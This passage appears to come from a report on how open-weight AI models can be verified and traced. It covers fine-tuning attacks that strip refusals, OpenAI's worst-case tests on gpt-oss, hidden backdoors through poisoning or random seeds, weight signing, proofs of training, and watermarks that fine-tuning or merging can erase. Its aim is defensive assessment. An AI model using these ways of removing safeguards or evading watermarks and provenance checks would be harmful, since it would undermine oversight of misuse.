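For now, a developer can name the attacks it tested and report how much effort the safeguards withstood. Heron's developer might state that it fine-tuned copies on 300 million tokens about nerve agents, using four training methods at twenty settings each, and that no copy scored above 30% on a named test. To make the claim meaningful, it should also say which weights the attacks changed, whether the testers tried rewriting the weights first, and whether they put useful documents in the prompt. Few developers publish anything like this. When Casper and colleagues reviewed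 the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release.

Such a claim is much weaker than a guarantee over all modifications. Differential privacy protects the patients in Heron's training data even from attacks nobody has invented, but a measured cost covers only the attacks that were tested. Outsiders can check the claim, though. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can repeat the attacks or try new ones, and each cheaper attack they find lowers the cost the developer can honestly claim.

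## Can outsiders verify how a model was made?

Anyone with Heron's weights can repeat an attack on them, but outsiders cannot repeat the model's training without the patients' letters. The weights alone do not show whether the developer removed texts about nerve agents or used DP-SGD. Hohensinner and colleagues note that a model's weights do not link back to its training data by default. Outsiders need further evidence to check a claim about training. The available evidence ranges from a free signature to cryptographic proofs that take far longer to produce than the training itself.

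### Hashes and signatures

The default version of a model on a sharing site can change, so researchers record the model's hash, a short code computed from its files, to state exactly which version they tested. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), for example, lists a hash for each of the many models it used.

A hash does not identify the publisher, so someone who replaces Heron with an altered copy can post the altered copy's hash beside it. A digital signature solves this problem. A program hashes every file in the release and signs the list of hashes with the developer's secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

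Users still need to know whose key signed a model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers signing software that accepts ordinary key pairs and certificates. The software also works with Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how users can check whether the claimed account signed a model.

A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly these files. It is not evidence that the model is good or safe. A developer can sign a model that it trained on stolen records, or unknowingly sign one with a backdoor that a stranger planted by poisoning the training data. A signature also doesn't cover modified copies, so a clinic that fine-tunes Heron has to sign its own version.

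Signing has become easier but is far from universal. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented a common format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. NVIDIA signs each version of the models it hosts in its own catalogue. OpenSSF describes an experiment with Kaggle, Google's model site, in which a prototype automatically signed models when their makers uploaded them. Hugging Face matters more for open models, but no recent count of signed models there seems to be public. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face before the common format existed. In March 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* still listed further standardisation under future directions.

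### Repeating the training

With a fully open model, outsiders can check much more. The best-known example is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released in November 2025 in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written by a member of the team, the weights came with the full training data, the code, the training logs, a technical report and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Wolfe writes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that anyone could retrain the models from scratch with these materials. Ai2 released an update, Olmo 3.1, that December.

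The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives training speeds of 7,700 tokens per second on each graphics processor for the smaller model and 1,960 for the larger. At those speeds, each trillion tokens takes about 36,000 processor-hours for the smaller model and 142,000 for the larger. If a processor rents for $2 an hour, rerunning six trillion tokens of training, roughly the length of Olmo 3's pretraining, would cost about $430,000 for the smaller model and $1.7 million for the larger. The larger model would take about five weeks on 1,000 processors. Later training stages and failed attempts would add to the cost. Reruns will also become more expensive as open models grow, and in October 2026 Ai2 released new training software for large models.

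Checkpoints let an outsider test the developer's account without repeating the whole training run. The outsider loads one, continues training on the published data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If a developer secretly used other data in 5% of the intervals between checkpoints, checking 60 intervals at random would catch this with 95% probability, provided each check were reliable. But a few hundred poisoned documents could fit into a single interval, which a random sample would probably miss. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) classes this kind of replay as evidence that takes little computation to obtain but is only statistical.

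Even an honest rerun usually will not reproduce the same file, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Olmo 3's training used a number format with about this much precision. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and software. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that results sometimes differ even between runs on the same machine. Each difference affects the next update, so the final weights and their hash will differ.

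The outsider therefore has to compare training errors and test scores, and decide how much difference to accept. A successful rerun shows that the published recipe produces a model like Olmo 3. It is weaker evidence that the published file came from exactly that recipe, because a small undisclosed change to the recipe could alter the results by less than the accepted difference.

A developer can make exact reruns possible if it plans for them. Allen and colleagues describe software that fixes the order of the additions, and a method that calculates with extra precision and records some of the rounding decisions. The developer would also have to publish the seed its software used to generate random numbers, so that outsiders could check the random choices too. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in those choices.

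### Tracing an answer to the training text

Published training data also lets people look for the source of an answer. In its release announcement, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data". Its OlmoTrace tool searches the training data for long word-for-word matches with the model's output and shows the documents that contain them. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reports that users can trace individual reasoning steps.

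A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but not that it caused the output. If a model writes "take this medicine with food", thousands of documents may contain the phrase, and the model might have written it without any particular one of them. A failed search is only weak evidence that the model worked out an answer itself, since it may have reworded a source, as an earlier Olmo model often did in Barbero and colleagues' experiment. The most direct way to test whether a document affected an output is to retrain the model without it, which is possible with Olmo 3 but far too expensive to do for every answer.

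### How a zero-knowledge proof of training works

Heron's developer cannot publish the patients' letters, so it cannot invite outsiders to rerun the training. In principle, it could give them a zero-knowledge proof instead. This is a cryptographic proof that a statement about hidden data or computation is true, and it reveals nothing else about them. The developer would proceed as follows:

1. It computes a short code, called a commitment, from the training data and another from the starting weights. The codes do not reveal the data, but the developer cannot later swap the data without the change showing.
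2. It rewrites the training calculation as equations between whole numbers. Functions that are awkward to write this way, such as exponentials, become lookups in a public table.
3. For each update, it proves that the model's predictions, the gradient and the new weights satisfy the equations. The last weights have to match the published ones.
4. It combines the proofs for all the steps into one certificate, which anyone can check.

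In Akgül, Borg and colleagues' *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the final certificate is 4 to 6 megabytes and a verifier can check it in under 0.2 seconds.

Verification can be this fast because nobody has to repeat the calculation. Much of a language model's computation is adding up products, and a method called sumcheck lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the developer claims that four hidden numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 2, add up to 10. They are the values of *f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + *x* − 2*y* when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

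The developer first adds up the formula over *y* and sends the result, 4 + 2*x*. At *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 this gives 4 and 6, which add up to 10 as claimed. The verifier picks a random number, say *x* = 5, where 4 + 2*x* is 14. The developer then sends *f*(5, *y*), which is 8 − 2*y*. Its values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 are 8 and 6, which add up to 14. The verifier picks, say, *y* = 7, and the developer uses its commitment to prove that *f*(5, 7) is −6, which matches 8 − 2 × 7.

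If the developer had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a different line in the first round. Two different lines cross at most once, so the verifier would miss the lie in that round only if it happened to pick the crossing point. In many real systems, the verifier picks from about 2²⁵⁶ numbers, so this practically never happens. A sum with 2ⁿ terms needs *n* rounds, so 30 rounds are enough for a billion terms.

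### Proofs of inference, training and privacy

Published systems prove different things. A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular output. A proof of training shows that the weights came from running a stated algorithm on committed data. Other proofs cover only a single property of training, such as correct clipping and noise in DP-SGD, or only the finished model's test score.

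The table gives resource requirements from Xia and colleagues and from Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*. The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so the figures show only rough scale.

| What the proof covers | System | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through a model with a 2,048-token text | zkLLM | 13 billion | 13 minutes |
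| One step of low-rank fine-tuning | VeriLoRA | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes |
| One step of full training | Kaizen | 10.1 million | 15 minutes |
| Clipping and noise, for one training example | VeriDP | Up to 11.2 million | 0.34–8.5 seconds |
| A test score on a 512-token text | zkLLMPoT | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds |
| A test score on a 512-token text | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

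Proving is slow partly because AI processors are built for short numbers, whereas many proofs use numbers about 256 bits long. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The computation fitted on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor only because the program handled one layer at a time.

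Fine-tuning is the most promising case. Low-rank fine-tuning leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which seems to be an earlier name for VeriLoRA, shows how to prove that the predictions, gradients and updates in this method were computed correctly. VeriLoRA's slowest figure is 249 seconds a step, so proving 1,000 steps would take nearly three days on one processor. That is about a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning itself, but feasible for a company. Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds a step, but this is hard to judge because Xia and colleagues found no model size for that system.

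Proving how a language model was pretrained is infeasible. At Kaizen's speed, it would take 2.8 years to prove as many training steps as VaultGemma used, even for a model with about one-hundredth as many parameters as VaultGemma.

A proof of private training would show whether the developer ran DP-SGD as described, which privacy audits cannot do. The proof has to be zero-knowledge, because anyone who learned the noise added during training could subtract it and undo the protection. So a developer cannot demonstrate its ε by publishing the random seed or full training logs. The developer also must not choose the noise alone, since it could then pick values near zero. One solution is for an auditor to contribute to the random numbers without seeing the result.

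Google trained VaultGemma on about 52 billion sequences, counting repeats. At VeriDP's reported speeds, proving the clipping and noise for that many examples would take 560 to 14,000 years on one processor core. Those speeds are for models at most about one-ninetieth of VaultGemma's size. Many cores could share the work, but Xia and colleagues identify memory as the system's main limit. An older system, Confidential-DPproof, took 100 hours for a simple classifier with 41,000 parameters, and the auditor had to stay connected throughout.

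### What open weights make unnecessary

zkLLMPoT proves how well a finished model scores, although its name includes the words "proof of training". An auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's error on medical text. The developer then commits to the model's weights before the auditor reveals the test texts, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. Finally, the developer runs the model and proves the score. For the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the commitment took another 138 to 206 seconds, but it is needed only once per model. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

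Liang and colleagues measured the proof's main operations separately, on artificial inputs, and added up the times rather than timing a complete proof. Some of the figures in their comparison of model sizes are estimates from measurements at other sizes. The proof also concerns a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the original. It does not cover the training data, the gradients or the updates. Liang and colleagues warn against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

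This method is useful when the weights are secret. If they are open, anyone can download the file and run the test, which is faster and needs no cryptography. Publication also replaces the commitment, because once Heron's file and its hash are public, a tester can write new questions that the developer could not have trained it on. A proof might still help people check a score for a model too large to run on their own machines.

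Proofs of inference remain useful when another company hosts an open model. A host that advertises Heron might save money by running a smaller or more compressed version. A user can compare some of the host's answers with those of the published file, allowing for rounding, but checking every answer this way is impractical. Proofs could cover every answer, but they are slow. The DeepProve system reached 174 tokens a minute with a version of GPT-2 that has only 124 million parameters. One company claims 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, which would be fast enough for a chat service, but Xia and colleagues point out that this figure comes from the company's blog and has not been peer reviewed.

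### What a proof about committed data leaves open

Even if Heron's developer could prove every training step, its commitment would fix which letters it used without showing whether it had obtained them lawfully. Akgül and colleagues include licences and usage limits in their commitment, so the proof can show that training kept to the recorded limits, but not that the recorded licences are genuine. Allen and colleagues describe the same problem with data from the web. Cryptography can prove that a program fetched a weather report from a particular site, but not that the report is accurate.

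One option is for a trusted body to sign the data. In Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday's *ZKPROV* (2025), a developer proves that its model is tied to a dataset with an authorised signature. This takes less than a second because the method skips the individual training steps, but the evidence is weaker. Namazi and colleagues claim a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the signed data, but this does not rule out exposure to other data.

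Claims that something is missing from the data are also hard to prove. Heron's developer might say that it removed every text about nerve agents. ZkAudit, a system that Allen and colleagues discuss, lets an auditor request any calculation on the committed data, so the auditor could count the documents that contain the word "sarin" without reading any of them. A count of zero would prove that the word is absent, but texts can describe a nerve agent without naming it. Someone has to write a program that recognises such texts, and the proof does not account for any that the program misses. ZkAudit reportedly took 328 seconds per training step for an image model with 3.5 million parameters.

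A proof can rule out training on anything besides the committed data only for the steps it covers. If it covers every step from random weights to the published file, no other text can have entered during those steps. If it starts from an existing model, as with low-rank fine-tuning, it doesn't cover what that model had already learned. Other data can also enter indirectly, for example through synthetic text that another model wrote, or through a tokenizer, as with VaultGemma.

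The developer may also have trained Heron many times on the same letters and published the version that scored best. Choosing that version can reveal something about the patients, and a proof that the published run was private would not account for this.

### Trusted hardware and referees

Remote attestation takes much less computation to check training. The chips that train the model sign a report containing hashes of the program, the data and the finished weights. Xia and colleagues describe it as fast, but it requires the same trust in the manufacturer and its signing keys as confidential computing on rented machines. That trust is harder to justify when the developer owns the chips, because the party being checked then has physical access to them for months. Akgül and colleagues add that trusted hardware alone cannot resolve disputes about which data a developer used. A hash of the data,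 like a commitment, does not show that the data were lawful.

Another approach is to have two companies run the same training and record a hash of the weights after each update, which requires neither special chips nor cryptographic proofs of every step. If their final hashes differ, a referee compares the hashes from halfway through, then keeps halving the interval until it finds the first update on which they disagree. It reruns only that update to see which company was wrong. For 100,000 updates, this takes about 17 comparisons. Training twice takes roughly double the compute, far less than a proof would need, and the method works if at least one company is honest. But both companies need exactly reproducible arithmetic and a full copy of the data, so Heron's developer would have to give the patients' letters to a second company.

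Developers have to prepare for all of these checks before training begins. Attestation requires protected chips from the first step, and a referee needs a hash after every update. Existing proof systems use whole-number arithmetic, so they cannot directly certify an ordinary training run after the fact. If Heron's developer took none of these steps, it may have no practical way to prove to outsiders how it made the published file, even if it is honest and has complete records.

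## Can copies and their outputs be traced after release?

Suppose an insurer receives a suspicious medical letter, and a new medical model appears on a sharing site. Heron's developer may want to know whether Heron wrote the letter and whether the new model is a modified copy of Heron. A signature can't answer either question, because it covers only the exact files the developer signed. Researchers have developed watermarks, which are hidden signals in a model's outputs, to answer the first question. They use fingerprints, which are features that people can use to recognise modified copies of a model, to answer the second.

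### Watermarks added during generation

The best-known text watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, changes how a program picks each token. The program uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" parts, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before picking a token as usual. Because the split depends on the preceding token, no word is favoured throughout the text.

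Someone with the key can recreate every split and count the green tokens. If green tokens make up a share γ of the vocabulary, a text of *T* tokens written without the key should contain about γ*T* of them. A text with *G* green tokens gets the score

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T* · γ · (1 − γ)).

With γ = ½ and 200 tokens, chance gives about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens is about 4.2 standard deviations above that average, which happens by chance roughly once in 70,000 texts. A 20-token text with the same share of green tokens, 13 out of 20, is only 1.3 standard deviations above average, so short texts are hard to judge. Predictable text is hard to mark at any length, because a model has to write "Lumpur" after "Kuala" whether or not that token is green.

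The model only calculates probabilities. The program that picks the tokens does the splitting and adds the extra scores, and anyone who runs an open-weight model chooses that program. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) that a user can pick tokens directly from the model's probabilities, which leaves the text without a watermark. Many people would do this without meaning to evade anything, because their software doesn't add a watermark by default.

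### Watermarks in the weights

To mark the outputs of an open-weight model, the developer has to change the weights. One way is distillation, in which the developer runs the original model with the green-token method switched on and fine-tunes a copy until its probabilities resemble the altered ones. The copy then favours green tokens whatever software runs it, and the same count detects its outputs.

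Another method, GaussMark, adds small secret random numbers to some of the weights. To test a text, the developer calculates how those weights would have to change to make the text more probable, then checks whether the changes correlate with the secret numbers. They tend to correlate when the text came from the marked model. This takes more computation than counting tokens because the developer must run the model on each text.

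Gloaguen and colleagues marked Llama 2 7B in several ways, made common changes to it and had each version write 100 texts of 200 tokens. The table shows the share of texts detected when the test wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts. The number in brackets is the texts' perplexity under another model. Lower values suggest more natural writing.

| Change to the marked model | Distilled green-token watermark | GaussMark |
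|---|---|---|
| None | 99% (6.6) | 99% (7.5) |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98% (6.6) | 97% (8.0) |
| Removal of half the weights | 100% (8.4) | 97% (10.5) |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% (7.7) | 68% (12.0) |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths | 55% (4.6) | 66% (5.8) |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 22% (5.5) | 29% (7.1) |

With 100 texts per version, a figure near 50% could be off by about 10 points, but the pattern is clear. Compression is designed to preserve a model's behaviour, so it preserves the watermark too. These results do not support the claim that compression can make watermarks undetectable, though Casper and colleagues cite the study as evidence for it. *OpenStamp* (2026), which describes a newer watermark for weights, also reports high detection rates after compression to 4 and 8 bits.

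Fine-tuning damages the watermark more, especially in text on the subject of the new training data. The maths row shows detection in general text, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that detection fell further when the same models wrote about maths. A clinic that fine-tuned Heron on appointment letters would therefore probably weaken the watermark most in the appointment letters the model writes.

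Some watermarks also reduce text quality too much. Gloaguen and colleagues left out one method because it badly degraded the text, and another because they could not train it to produce good enough text.

### Attempts to make them last

Longer training helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled the green-token watermark into a small GPT-2 model using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After fine-tuning on maths, the test detected the watermark in 81% of texts instead of 48%, with 1% false alarms. After fine-tuning on web text, the improvement was smaller, from 47% to 63%. Training on this scale would be expensive for a large model.

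Merging is a common way to lose a watermark by accident, since Hugging Face hosts over 40,000 merged models. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen et al., 2026) describes a distillation method that prepares the watermark for merging. At each step, the method temporarily blends the marked model with the unmarked original in a random proportion and adjusts the marked model so that the blend also favours green tokens.

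The tests mainly used Llama 3.1 8B. With one common merging method, the technique raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points over ordinary distillation, and by up to 51 points. Before merging, the two versions were about equally easy to detect and produced text of about equal quality. Both were watermarked, so the comparison doesn't show that watermarking itself leaves text quality unchanged.

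Fine-tuning still reduced detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject the model was fine-tuned on, and to 28–40% on other subjects. Merging two fine-tuned copies restored part of the signal, because both came from the marked model.

### What the proofs cover

For some watermarks, a developer can prove how rarely the test accuses unmarked text. GaussMark's score is

*z* = (**ε** · **g**) / (σ‖**g**‖),

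where **ε** holds the secret numbers, σ is their standard deviation and **g** is the direction that would make the text more probable. If someone wrote the text without any influence from **ε**, then *z* follows the standard bell curve exactly, whatever the text is about. The developer can choose a threshold that such a text would pass once in a million times. Modified copies elsewhere cannot change this rate, because the developer runs the test on its own stored weights.

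Proving that a watermark will survive requires much stronger assumptions. In 2024, Miranda Christ and three colleagues published a scheme that adds a secret random number to each token's score. They proved that, under certain assumptions about what the person modifying the model knows, nobody can remove the watermark without ruining the text. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the proof as assuming that this person makes random changes.

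Random changes fail partly because very little of a random change lies in the watermark's direction. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the secret numbers form a vector with 32,000 coordinates. A random vector with that many coordinates typically has only about 1/√32,000, or 0.6%, of its length along the secret one. Random changes would have to be roughly 180 times as large as the watermark to cancel it by luck, which would ruin the model's writing.

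Fine-tuning pulls the model towards ordinary text rather than changing it at random. The secretly favoured tokens are no more common than usual in that text, so many small updates combine to weaken the watermark. When Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned a model marked with this scheme on web text for 2,500 steps, detection fell from 98% to 23%. The theorem can still be correct, but its assumptions do not describe a clinic adapting Heron to its own records.

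### Recognising modified copies

A developer can plant a fingerprint by training a model to give a particular reply to a secret prompt. If the reply is eight random letters, an unrelated model has about a 1 in 200 billion chance of guessing it. The developer can test a suspected copy through a website, without seeing its weights. This fingerprint is a harmless backdoor, and further training may weaken it, as it did some of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

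Other fingerprints need no preparation. Casper and colleagues cite statistical tests that compare two sets of weights to judge whether the models were trained independently. One such test, by Sally Zhu and colleagues, relies on the units in a layer having no natural order. In two models trained separately from random weights, unit 17 of one has no special connection with unit 17 of the other. A tester can measure how similar the models are unit by unit, then shuffle one model's units 999 times and measure again each time. If the models are unrelated, the original order has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the highest similarity.

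Fine-tuning usually changes each unit only slightly, so a modified copy still matches its parent. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair. The proven false-match rate depends on assumptions about how the models were designed and trained, and the simple version of the test also assumes that nobody tried to hide a model's ancestry.

If a model-sharing site compared each new upload with 10,000 older models at a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, it would get about ten false matches per upload. The site could demand stronger evidence by using more shuffles, but each comparison would take longer. Casper and colleagues say that charting the models on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods. They add that existing methods mostly trace copies with a single parent and have trouble with merged models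 or models trained on another model's outputs. They also know of no standard benchmark for how well watermarks survive realistic combinations of changes, such as compression followed by fine-tuning.

A fingerprint sends nothing back to the developer, so it can show where a copy came from only after somebody finds the copy or gets answers from it. If a clinic runs a modified Heron on an offline computer, nobody outside the clinic can test it. If the clinic uploads its copy, a match can show that the copy came from Heron, but not how many people use it or what for.

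### Europe's duty to mark AI-generated content

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Outsiders must also be able to detect that the content is artificial. Exceptions include tools that only assist with standard editing. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

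The duty applies to AI systems, such as a chatbot or a letter-writing program, and not to models as such. Reed Smith, another law firm, explains that an open-source licence does not exempt a system, but that the final guidelines treat open-source components, including models, separately. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. It makes no difference whether the system is free. A company that modifies another provider's system and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. (The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.)

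If Heron's developer publishes only the weights, the marking duty therefore probably does not apply to it. If it also runs a public Heron chatbot, it has to mark the chatbot's answers. A hospital that builds a letter-writing program on Heron would probably have to mark the letters, even if only its own staff use the program. The developer running the chatbot and the hospital each control the software that picks the tokens, so they can add a watermark during generation.

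A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how to comply. Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice On Marking And Labelling* (2026) reports that, under the code, no single technique is sufficient and providers should use at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as a watermark and metadata (information stored alongside the content). Providers should also offer detection tools to outsiders. But copied text easily loses its metadata, and the code allows a single layer for free-form text that cannot carry metadata, according to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*.

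The European Commission also lets model developers sign the code so they can help the companies that build on their models. William Fry, a law firm, says general-purpose model developers are encouraged to build marking into the model even when the duty does not bind them. Heron's developer could publish watermarked weights together with a detector. A company that fine-tuned those weights would still need to test whether the watermark survived, and might have to add its own. None of this constrains a fraudster who runs Heron privately. Tse and colleagues list the lack of enforceable content labelling among the misuse risks of open weights.

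### What a match or a missing mark tells an investigator

Tracing works best when the people who run a model support it. If a hospital keeps Heron's watermark, it can separate the model's letters from its doctors' letters, for instance before using the letters to train another model. Ancestry tests can help researchers study how models spread and help developers enforce licences. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these tools to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though people can avoid leaving prints. According to the paper, the main obstacle will probably be getting model-sharing sites to adopt the tools.

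A watermark in a letter is evidence that some copy of Heron wrote it, but every copy carries the same watermark, so a match does not identify the user. A missing watermark is much weaker evidence that no copy wrote it. Suppose an investigator thinks a letter is equally likely to have come from a fine-tuned copy of Heron or from a person. The test detects 22% of the copy's letters, the rate found for the distilled watermark after fine-tuning on web text, and wrongly flags 5% of letters written by people. Finding the watermark would raise the probability that the copy wrote the letter from 50% to 81%, while not finding it would lower the probability only to 45%.

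The letter could also come from a model that never had a watermark. Casper and colleagues reviewed the published reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025 and found no mention of watermarks or any other way of tracing the models.

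## Who can give assurance when nobody controls the copies?

Nobody can supervise every copy of Heron, but several organisations control something that affects its safety, and each can make credible promises only about what it controls. The developer decides what to publish and when, model-sharing sites decide what to list, and each hospital decides how to run its own copy. Outside testers can check others' claims, and regulators can impose duties on organisations in their jurisdiction.

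### The developer's worst-case test

Before publishing weights, a developer has to consider the versions other people might make. OpenAI did this by building dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b itself. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the company's "High" risk level in cybersecurity or in biology and chemistry. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

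Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the experiments. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who still could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward:

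1. To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and its general abilities survived.
2. To raise its skill in biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions. They also had it look for errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols.
3. To raise its hacking skill, they trained it on 264 practice challenges with a command line and a browser.

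They compared the results with those from o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and from the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It scored below o3 on all the hacking tests, and without hints it completed none of the simulated attacks on whole networks. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached High, and the company published the weights.

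The result depends on the attacker OpenAI imagined. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and they did not put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, which probably understated what those models could do and so exaggerated how much gpt-oss added.

Comparing a new model only with existing ones can also let risk build up over successive releases. Suppose every developer accepts a model that scores 4 points more than the best open model on a test of dangerous skills. Ten such releases in a row would raise the score by 40 points, although each seemed harmless compared with the last. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider the total risk as well as the increase.

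Like OpenAI, Thinking Machines has published such a test. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) describes how the company fine-tuned its Inkling models to stop refusing requests and found the altered versions no more dangerous than existing open models. The test was narrower than OpenAI's because the company did not also train the models to be better at biology or hacking.

### Staged release and GLM-5.3

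A developer can also widen access gradually and learn from each stage before it publishes the weights, which cannot be undone. On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security organisations got access first, followed by API users. Z.AI published the weights at the end of August.

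Until that last step, Z.AI could have closed accounts, changed the filters or cancelled the release. The delay also gave defenders some time to prepare. Thinking Machines compares this to telling a software company about a flaw privately, so that it can issue a fix before the public finds out.

Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, though IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* cautions that these are the company's own figures. Unless Z.AI had warned the projects well before August, two weeks left them little time to write fixes and their users even less time to install them.

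Delaying a release until a fixed date gives weaker assurance than delaying it until the model passes a stated test. Thinking Machines favours staged release and says the stages should not lead automatically to open weights, but it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

### Four factors and three zones

Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, propose a way to make such decisions in their risk management framework. Tse and colleagues judge a release on four factors:

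- The deployment environment is where and how people will run the model, and what oversight they will have there.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm, from a skilled criminal to a careless operator.
- The enabling capability is what the model makes possible, including after a well-resourced attacker has fine-tuned it.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm, for instance by patching software quickly or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

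A release crosses the threshold when the first three create more danger than the fourth can absorb. Whether the same model is acceptable could therefore change from year to year.

Tse and colleagues argue that the capability threshold for treating a model as dangerous should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Suppose a hosted model and an open one contain the same knowledge about toxins. The hosted model's developer can block suspicious users, but the open model is available to everyone at once, including people who can remove its safeguards and share the result.

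A model falls into one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if people make malicious versions, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after publication, only measures elsewhere in society, such as faster patching, can still reduce the risk.

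The framework gives no figure for how much lower the thresholds should be, and it relies on an overall judgement instead of a test for each factor, so two developers could apply it honestly to the same model and disagree. Z.AI co-authored the framework and releases open models, and the framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of good staging. An outsider cannot use the framework to check whether Z.AI chose the right zone.

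### What platforms can enforce

On its own pages, a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face can remove a file, label a model's origins, or let a publisher require people to identify themselves before downloading. These measures deter casual users.

Hosting sites' access rules stop working once somebody shares a model's files elsewhere. In 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved applicants, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that even within hosting sites, restrictions on an original model often do not carry over to modified copies.

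Companies that run open models for customers have more control because they handle each request, much as the developer of a closed model does. Z.AI makes use of this in its licence for GLM-5.3, which requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before they offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The requirement does not cover smaller hosts or criminals who run the model on private servers.

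A licence gives assurance only to the extent that it can be enforced. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade. Z.AI might be able to sue a large cloud company that broke its licence, but it cannot sue someone it cannot identify.

### What a hospital can promise about its own system

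After release, the deployer, the organisation that uses the model, can offer the strongest assurance because it can specify exactly what it is vouching for. A hospital can store one version of Heron, record its hash, and fix the software, settings and instructions used with it. It can also decide which staff may use the system, log every letter and answer, and repeat its tests before putting any change into use.

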